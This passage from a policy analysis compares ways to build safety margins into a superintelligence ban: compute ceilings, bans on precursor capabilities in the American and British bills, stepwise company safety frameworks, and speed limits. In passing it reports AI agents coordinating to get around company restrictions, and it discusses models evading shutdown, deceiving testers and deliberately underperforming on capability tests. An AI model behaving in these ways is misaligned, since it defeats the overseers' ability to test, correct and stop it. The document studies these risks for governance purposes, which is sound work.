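MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, gives a still higher estimate. It estimates how quickly smaller runs can match an ability that a larger run has already reached, which is the rate that matters for a ceiling. The median of its estimates is sixteenfold a year, and the author expected about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

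| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Years until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 run | Ceiling that would preserve the margin after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 2.1 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
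| 60-fold | MIRI, figure in the title | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

In the last two rows, the ceiling would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require permission. A run of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP takes 16 H100s about five hours.

The higher figures are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its estimate too high, partly because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Newer models also often reason for longer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute may be offset by the extra compute needed to run them. But Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain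 at several-fold, "possibly even ten times or more", and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. I would not trust any single row of the table, but a drafter should plan for a margin that lasts about two years, not four.

All these rates describe a world in which researchers share ideas and test them on ever larger runs. Progress might slow under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that better algorithms help much more at large scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic improvements may have brought only a twentyfold gain, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier study that Ho led. This is only modestly reassuring, because MIRI's ceiling is a hundred million times higher than 10^16 FLOP.

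Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from a single change: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. On the same logarithmic scale, an invention of that size would use up 43% of a hundredfold margin at once, perhaps before any regulator knew about it.

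Officials could lower the ceiling as methods improved. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. The change then lapses unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. In the earlier version on the book's website, a majority of a 15-member council was enough. In both versions, the margin shrinks as methods improve, and restoring it takes a vote. If the ceiling fell automatically on a schedule, a vote would instead be needed to stop the cuts.

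Some of the margin is already gone. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling was set with the methods of mid-2025 in mind, and no government has adopted the agreement. After 16 months of threefold yearly gains in training efficiency, a 10^24 FLOP run can achieve about what took 4 × 10^24 FLOP then, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

### Why the authors also want to restrict research

The main objection to a ceiling on training compute is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. The ceiling doesn't count the extra compute a finished model can use on each answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits with further gains in ability. Better methods also weaken the link between training compute and ability.

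The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds 1.6 doublings, and a sixfold gain adds 2.6. If the sixfold estimate is right, a ceiling on compute alone would stop less than half of the growth in effective compute.

Scher and colleagues largely accept the objection and conclude that governments must restrict research too. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the ceiling meaningful. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to track falls by two-thirds every year, so the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would be looking for ordinary consumer computers.

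The draft would therefore restrict research on general training methods, training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The paper argues that this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. It cites as one precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out.

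In April 2026, MIRI published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which considers whether covert training on scattered chips could undermine an agreement.

The draft's research rules bring back the vagueness that the compute ceiling was supposed to avoid. The ceiling is precise, at a total of 10^24 FLOP, but the rules restrict methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and "significantly" has no clear threshold. A special division of the technical body would have to decide case by case which methods qualify.

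Data is another difficulty. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may account for most of the progress credited to algorithms. MIRI's draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods it controls. But a chemist who writes a thousand excellent practice problems is not obviously doing AI research, and officials who interview AI researchers would probably not interview her.

The authors' biggest concession is about approaches to AI other than today's neural networks. These might need far less compute, and perhaps only a few researchers with commonly available hardware, in which case neither the ceiling nor the chip inspections would detect the work. The authors think the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments waited.

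## A ban on the capabilities that come before superintelligence

Lawmakers can name precursor capabilities, which are abilities that fall short of superintelligence but might lead to it or make it hard to stop, and forbid anyone to build a system that has one. The margin is the gap between the first forbidden ability and superintelligence, and nobody has to express it in FLOP or hours. The ban would still apply to a system that could become dangerous with too little compute to exceed a limit on training runs, although inspectors would have to find it first.

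### Why a list might work better than a number

The safety margin under a compute ceiling shrinks as methods improve, but a ban on AI that can help someone make a nerve agent stays just as strong. It would apply just as clearly to a model that could do this in 2030 with a thousandth of today's compute.

A list of banned capabilities is also easier to draft than a compute ceiling. To set a ceiling, drafters need some idea of how large a training run would be catastrophic, and nobody knows that. They can put evading shutdown on a list as long as they agree that people should be able to switch an AI system off. Many of the capabilities are also dangerous whether or not they lead to superintelligence, so a senator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction still has a reason to vote against AI that designs pathogens.

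The disadvantage is timing, since testers can't check for an ability until the model exists.

### From red lines to bills

Scientists proposed such lists before any legislator did. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing that set out "red lines" for AI. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or unduly increase its own power. The last red line protects the tests for the others by forbidding systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross a red line. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

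In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and left them to decide what those should be. The call did not propose a ban on superintelligence. The American and British bills of 2026 adopted the idea of forbidden abilities as a lower limit beneath such a ban.

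### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

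The second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and is just as hard to test safely. The first is much looser than the definition this report uses. A system slightly better than people in 60% of domains would count under the bill. The height of the bill's threshold depends heavily on whether "human" means a typical adult or the best expert in each field, but on either reading it is some way below this report's.

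The bill also bans systems short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article by an opponent, quotes this wording. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including deploying it only inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably evading shutdown, since the Office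 of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a forbidden ability.

Four of these abilities also appear in the Beijing statement, but the bill is stricter about AI research. The scientists objected to a system that could improve itself without human approval, while the bill forbids the capacity to automate AI research whether or not a human approves each step.

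The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It could therefore end before anyone had learned how to control a superintelligent system, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires a scientific consensus first. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

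The list of precursors, as Reason describes it, has no size threshold. A model like DeepSeek-R1 is small enough to fall outside the pause, but its developer would still break the law if the model had a listed trait.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that these sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people outside companies who violate the law recklessly, and that the government could seize assets and intellectual property. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a forced dissolution that revokes the company's charter and permanently ends its business.

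The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but for systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown, it would supervise the removal of those abilities. This assumes that developers can remove an ability from a model. They can often train a model not to use an ability, but the ability may remain, and further training can bring it back.

As of December 2026, the bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

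### The British bill

ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The group's outline, *UK ASI Draft Bill*, lists three purposes for the bill: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, to "monitor and restrict" its precursors, and to begin the UK's effort to lead negotiations on an international agreement. The outline doesn't define superintelligence or name any precursors.

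"Monitor and restrict" is weaker than the American prohibition. It would let a regulator watch a system with a precursor ability, or license it under conditions, whereas the American bill makes possessing such a system a crime. This is easier on companies, and it gives officials a reason to look for early signs of an ability instead of waiting until they can prove an offence. But the size of the safety margin would depend on how strictly the regulator used its powers.

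Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. The government has refused to back it, and bills without government support rarely get enough parliamentary time to become law.

### Abilities that no test has drawn out

The sponsors of the American bill, Sanders and Casar, used a wider definition of superintelligence when they first described the bill in early September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most" domains. Neither the press release nor Stan's account of the bill's text includes the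 words about modification, so the sponsors may well have dropped them.

A ban would cover much less if it left out abilities that a system can easily be modified to exhibit. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about making pathogens. Testers ask such questions, get refusals, and record that the model does not exhibit the ability. Then someone with a copy spends an afternoon training it to answer. A law that covers only what a system exhibits would make the model illegal only after that training, while the broader law would make it illegal from the start and the developer responsible for finding out. The same goes for abilities that appear when someone gives a model a better tool, a longer memory or more time to reason.

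The phrase therefore creates its own margin. In the invented example, where the line is a time horizon of 1,000 hours, suppose an easy modification could quadruple a system's horizon. Any system that tested above 250 hours would then be illegal. Legislators don't have to choose the factor of four, because it depends on what people can do to the model, and it would grow as they found better techniques.

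But the phrase also makes a developer's legal position hard to predict. A system could be lawful when a company released it and unlawful a year later, without any change to the system, because someone had discovered an easy way to improve it. "Easily" would also need a definition. A regulator could set a budget, for example any modification that uses less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and require testers to use that much trying to improve the system. A court could then decide from evidence whether the testers had used the budget properly.

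Even without the phrase, the bill's recklessness standard would probably cover some hidden abilities. In law, people are generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, so an executive who suspected that a model could do more than its tests showed, and chose not to look, might be liable. An executive whose team had looked hard and found nothing probably would not be, even if the model did have hidden abilities, so the standard would not close the elicitation gap.

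### What makes an ability a precursor

Reason quotes "could lead to" as the bill's test for a precursor, and several of the listed traits do not fit it well. Automating AI research could plainly lead to superintelligence. Evading shutdown, hacking and deceiving people do not make a system more capable, but they would make it harder for people to stop one that was improving. Helping with weapons neither makes a system more capable nor makes it harder to stop. A model that could only design toxins might be extremely dangerous without being any closer to superintelligence, and a government could ban it under weapons law.

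A better reason to include weapons is that a general-purpose system that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is probably good at many other difficult things, so the ability indicates how advanced the system is. But if a developer removes the relevant biology from the training data, the model may be unable to give that guidance while remaining just as good at mathematics, programming and planning. This would make the public safer from biological weapons, but it would not widen the margin below superintelligence.

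A good precursor to ban is an ability that a system needs to become superintelligent. It must also arrive late enough that the ban leaves most useful AI alone, and early enough that there is still time to act. The first condition alone is not enough, because a superintelligent system would by definition have every important cognitive ability, including chess. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, so a ban triggered by chess would have outlawed decades of harmless software. Nobody can deduce the order in which abilities will arrive from a definition. AI systems have gained abilities in an uneven order, and some may arrive together in one training run.

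Of the listed abilities, automating AI research fits this test best, because a system that could do it might produce its own successors. A later section examines how quickly that could happen. Automating AI research is also the ability companies most want, so banning it would cost developers a great deal, whereas banning the ability to evade shutdown would cost them little because that ability doesn't help sell products.

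### The sorites for each item on the list

A developer whose model is 1% better than a legal one can still argue that the difference is too small to matter, but now it has to make that argument about a particular ability. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason grants that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but holds that "automate" needs no such judgement.

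A ban on these earlier capabilities also needs a safety margin. OpenAI's agents already complete some of the company's research tasks unaided, and someone has to decide whether that counts as the capacity to automate AI research or only parts of it. In the press release, Casar described AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". By that description, a system has the capability only once humans are no longer needed. The bill's wording also covers systems that greatly speed up human researchers. A long series of models lies between those two points, and step 2 of the paradox applies to each of them.

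The abilities that people worry about most also come in degrees. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which holds that loss of control would require systems able to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that current systems lack these abilities at the levels needed. If a ban lists abilities without specifying levels, a court will have to decide what level is dangerous.

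Evading shutdown comes closest to a yes-or-no trait, because lawmakers could set the permitted rate at zero. But testers can't confirm a rate of zero. If a model never evades shutdown in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it does so less than about once in 1,000 trials.

A ban on capabilities that "could lead to" superintelligence again faces the argument that would extend it down to the pocket calculator. If lawmakers forbid automated AI research because it could lead to superintelligence, they have the same reason to forbid the ability to write good code, because that could lead to automated AI research. They could then forbid the ability to read code on the same grounds. A fixed list of forbidden capabilities ends this chain by stipulation, as a threshold score on a test would.

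Listing specific capabilities still makes a ban easier to draft. Researchers could roughly measure whether a system greatly accelerates AI research by timing their work with and without it. Lawmakers could then replace "greatly" with "by at least a factor of two." No comparable experiment could show whether a system exceeds humans in most domains, because people would first have to agree on the domains.

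The rule that one trait is enough also affects error rates. If a test for each of the six abilities misses it 30% of the time, and the errors are independent, all six tests would miss a system with all six abilities only about once in 1,400 cases. But if each test also wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, the six together would flag about 26% of them. The 1-in-1,400 figure is probably too optimistic, because the errors would not be independent. A weak effort to draw out a model's abilities, or a model that deliberately did badly, would make all six tests less reliable at once.

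### Abilities that nobody listed

The traits on the American list closely match the events that caused alarm in the summer of 2026. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited AI systems that had hacked into other companies, AI that had helped create new viruses, and more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. Hacking and weapons are on the list, but neither the sponsors nor reporters have named secret coordination among many AI systems as one of the traits.

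The list also omits long-term planning, though it is one of the three abilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects with loss of control. It was probably left out because it is useful, since a system that couldn't plan would be poor at running a project or managing a supply chain. A list that leaves out useful abilities is easier to pass, but some of the most important steps towards superintelligence will be useful.

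The bill's effect on an unlisted ability depends on whether the six traits are examples or a complete list. If they are examples, a prosecutor could argue that any new ability "could lead to" superintelligence, which is true of almost any improvement. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a law with 20-year sentences would be an obvious one to challenge. If the list is complete, people would know what the law forbids, but a developer could lawfully build a system with a dangerous seventh ability until Congress amended the list.

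Congress could instead let the new department add abilities to the ban by regulation, on the advice of the scientific board that the bill creates. That would be much faster than an amendment, but someone would still have to notice the ability first. The bill's sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July.

Casar has since moved towards a shorter list. In November he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Reason reports that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would therefore need its own definition, but it would be easier to explain and would still cover the listed capability with the strongest case for being a precursor to superintelligence.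 However, the whole safety margin would then depend on one test, with no others to catch a system that passed it by mistake.

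## Triggers set early, with duties that grow step by step

A compute ceiling and a list of forbidden abilities both leave developers unrestricted until they cross the limit, at which point they have broken the law. The companies that build the strongest systems have written rules for themselves that tighten gradually. Development continues while testers check each step, and each warning adds a duty, up to a duty to stop.

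The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes false alarms less harmful. A government with a single trigger has to choose between stopping harmless models and allowing dangerous ones. If the first trigger only obliges a developer to report its results, a false alarm takes up a few weeks of staff time, so legislators can set that trigger at a level that would be far too strict for a ban. With the line at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, as in the invented example, a developer might have to notify a regulator at 50 hours, admit inspectors at 100, show at 250 that thieves could not copy the model, and stop at 500. The strongest public systems, at about 40 hours, would carry no duties yet, but their developers would know which duties came next.

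Developers also learn things from more capable models that they could not learn from weaker ones. For example, testers can find out how well a safeguard holds against a skilled deceiver only if they have a model with some skill at deceiving. The public also gets the benefit of each new model until someone finds evidence against the next one. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, but a stepwise rule would probably have allowed it after a test.

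This approach assumes that AI capabilities grow smoothly enough for some test to fall between the harmless and dangerous levels, and that developers act on the warnings they get.

### From a dangerous ability to a halt

Anthropic (2023) published the first full set of such rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, a model would reach the next level of danger if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted anything a model could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training cost, an amount that would almost certainly be enough to undo any trained refusals.

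The next step is to find a warning test that a model will pass before it becomes dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies writing their own rules, describes how to look for one. Testers choose a task that any system with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. They then try hard to get the model to complete it, using further training, better tools and several copies working together, as a determined criminal might. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability. For chemical and biological weapons, testers could give non-experts harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't.

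The rule must then limit how much progress can happen between tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The last part is what must happen when a model passes the warning test. If Anthropic already had the protections for the next level, it could switch them on and carry on training. Otherwise it had to pause and find out how dangerous the model really was. There were three possible findings:

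- The warning had come too early. Anthropic could write new tests, with its board's approval, and resume.
- The model was close to the dangerous level. Training stayed paused until the company had defined the next level and put its protections in place.
- The model was already past the dangerous level. Anthropic would lock down the weights, the network's adjustable values, which are what a thief would need to run it. Its chief executive and head of security would then meet with others to decide whether to delete them.

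The protections grew stricter with each level. In 2023 Anthropic guarded its model weights against opportunistic thieves. At the next level it would have to keep out criminal and terrorist groups and make theft expensive even for a state. It could not release a model at that level until leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it.

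### The first step sizes

Anthropic called its margin a "safety buffer" and aimed for a factor of six. A model that only just set off the warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a model narrowly fails to set off the warning, and its developer tests it again after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The model then has at most four-sixths of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous. The second test catches it with a factor of 1.5 to spare, and training can continue during testing.

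Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, left a smaller margin. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It designed its warning tests so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within a factor of six of the dangerous level. Because the interval and the margin were the same size, in the worst case a model could fall just short of triggering the warning and reach the dangerous level as the next test began. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post from that time, adds that the company did not commit to the interval.

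OpenAI chose the shortest interval between tests. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. If the warning threshold were set at a sixth of the dangerous level, testing that often would catch a model by the time it reached a third of that level.

The sixfold figure did not last. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its record and found that it had finished one round of testing three days late. More seriously, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its staff had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions", which the company thought adequate while models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

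Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month one to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That concern is reasonable, since a rushed test brings out less of what a model can do, and rushed tests could miss more than thorough ones run half as often. But in 2023 the company had expected to test more often as danger grew, and had suggested testing at every doubling for the higher levels.

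### The versions in force in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 since 8 July, uses regular risk reports rather than a numerical buffer or a compute interval. The company publishes a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

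Anthropic's duty to halt is now conditional. It commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay then lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has demonstrably strong safety measures, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

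Its reason is that danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops, the company with the weakest protections sets the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research institute, concludes that being honest about this is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. That fairly defends the company's candour, but it also concedes that a stepwise rule loses its last step when a single company writes it for itself. This is a reason for governments to write the rule instead.

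Google DeepMind has moved closer to the stepwise idea. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described applying protections before a model reaches the dangerous levels the company calls Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which bring in assessment and protections earlier, in proportion to the risk. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

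METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes two levels in OpenAI's second framework. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine specified when or how often to test, and eight had conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's policy before its rewrite.

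Companies prefer capability thresholds because a model's abilities are more closely linked to harm than its training compute is, and easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

### What the EU asks for

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and people getting round the safeguards.

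These are the right things to allow for, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer and 1% budget were meant to address the first two. But the clause sets no number, unit or method of calculation. A company could call a factor of 1.2 appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would have no figure to cite. The code does require the company to describe and justify how it reaches its decision, so an inspector could at least examine its reasoning.

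The same measure, as METR quotes it, also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that "has not been reached by the model". If a company's newest model reaches the top tier, the company therefore has to define a higher one, so that it always has another trigger ahead of it.

### What experts agreed on

In autumn 2024, while companies were revising their first frameworks, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford surveyed experts on how thresholds should work. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 people, out of 379 invited, who rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

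The experts largely endorsed the stepwise design:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies should test at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Passing a capability threshold should bring extra protections | 1.21 |
| There should be several tiers of capability threshold | 0.90 |
| A company that passes a capability threshold without adequate protections should pause | 0.83 |
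| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Companies alone should set the thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts showed weaker support for stopping development than for testing and protections. They disagreed most about the statements on training compute and on using capability thresholds to decide on a pause. They were much more willing to stop at "red lines", meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever the protections, with an average of 1.27 for pausing development. That suggests many would accept duties that grow step by step and end in a prohibition, which is roughly what a ban with early triggers would be.

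Respondents from private companies were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since none asked whether thresholds were the right tool. The answers give little guidance on how large a margin should be, and they predate two years of rapid progress. Still, they are some evidence that the halt at the end is the disputed part of the design.

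### Limiting the speed instead of the level

Every margin so far is measured in capability, but people need time to act on a warning. Engineers need months to secure a data centre and regulators need months to hire inspectors, however quickly models are improving. How much time a margin gives them depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's current policy uses the example of a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency. The fivefold growth in compute and Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain in efficiency, both from the discussion of compute ceilings, would together give a thirtyfold gain. At twice the pace of Anthropic's example, the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

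| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to grow 2-fold | Months to grow 4-fold | Months to grow 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 30-fold | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81-fold | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If a developer tested only every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the slowest of these rates and ninefold at the fastest. The same sixfold margin would be enough at the slowest rate but too small at the fastest.

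A limit on speed addresses this problem. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* took up the idea in July 2026, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic has committed to the evaluators, which it can do alone. It cannot slow the industry without the other companies, for the reason it gave when it made its own duty to halt conditional.

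If governments did agree on a limit of ninefold growth a year, a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level would always leave nearly ten months to respond, and nobody would need to know in advance where that level was. The sorites argument would also be much weaker, because the limit would apply to the year's total growth, however many updates a developer divided it into.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already limited the pace of development in another way. The company promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to protect them, which tied the pace to progress on safety rather than to a fixed schedule. That is better in principle, because ten months is enough only if engineers can finish the work in that time. But it is harder to enforce, because someone has to judge whether the protections are good enough, while a yearly rate sets a numerical limit.

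The rate is hard to measure, however. Inspectors would have to infer effective compute from how well models perform, and developers hold most of the data. Progress also comes in jumps. An invention as large as the transformer, which Scher and colleagues put at 7.2-fold, would use up about 90% of a ninefold yearly allowance at once. A developer that made such an advance in January would have to train smaller models for the rest of the year, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

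Negotiators would also have to decide whose speed to limit. If the limit applies to each company's own progress, the leader stays ahead permanently, which gives the companies behind it a strong reason to refuse. If it applies only to the most advanced model in the world, the others can catch up, and more companies will then be as close to the banned level as the leader and able to cross it.

A speed limit by itself only delays when developers reach the line. Similarly, Quinn's self-torturer would end up no better off if he turned his dial once a month instead of once a week, unless he used the extra time to find out where to stop.

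## The case against a margin

All the margins described so far restrict some harmless AI systems to stop a dangerous one. Some people who want to ban superintelligence think the ban should cover only superintelligence. Others who support a ban would require developers to prove their systems safe instead of setting a fixed numerical limit. Some people oppose any ban.

In late 2025 the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate between two people who hold these views, transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark is an MIT professor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Ball worked in the Trump White House, where he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan.

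### Proof of safety instead of a number

Tegmark wants governments to regulate superintelligence as they regulate medicines and aircraft. A drug company runs clinical trials, measures side effects and benefits, and takes the results to independent experts, who decide whether the drug does more good than harm. Under Tegmark's plan, an AI company would have to convince an "FDA for AI", named after the US drug regulator, that its system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control. The law would not need to define superintelligence, because the company would have to define and measure it.

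Tegmark's example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would let through a drug that damaged kidneys, so regulators ask for evidence about every side effect. The same reasoning counts against a list of forbidden abilities, which would miss any that nobody thought to include. Tegmark says thalidomide harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the total was roughly 10,000 worldwide. Very few were American because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

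He wants developers to go "full steam ahead" on tools short of superintelligence that people can control. He mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save over a million lives a year. He would keep the traditional method of learning from accidents and then regulating for these tools, and abandon it only where even one mistake would be unacceptable, as with hydrogen bombs.

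This plan also has a margin. Tegmark says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a nuclear reactor. Somebody chose that figure, and any such calculation could be wrong, so a regulator has to decide how far below the limit the estimate should be. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes the margin part of the standard of proof.

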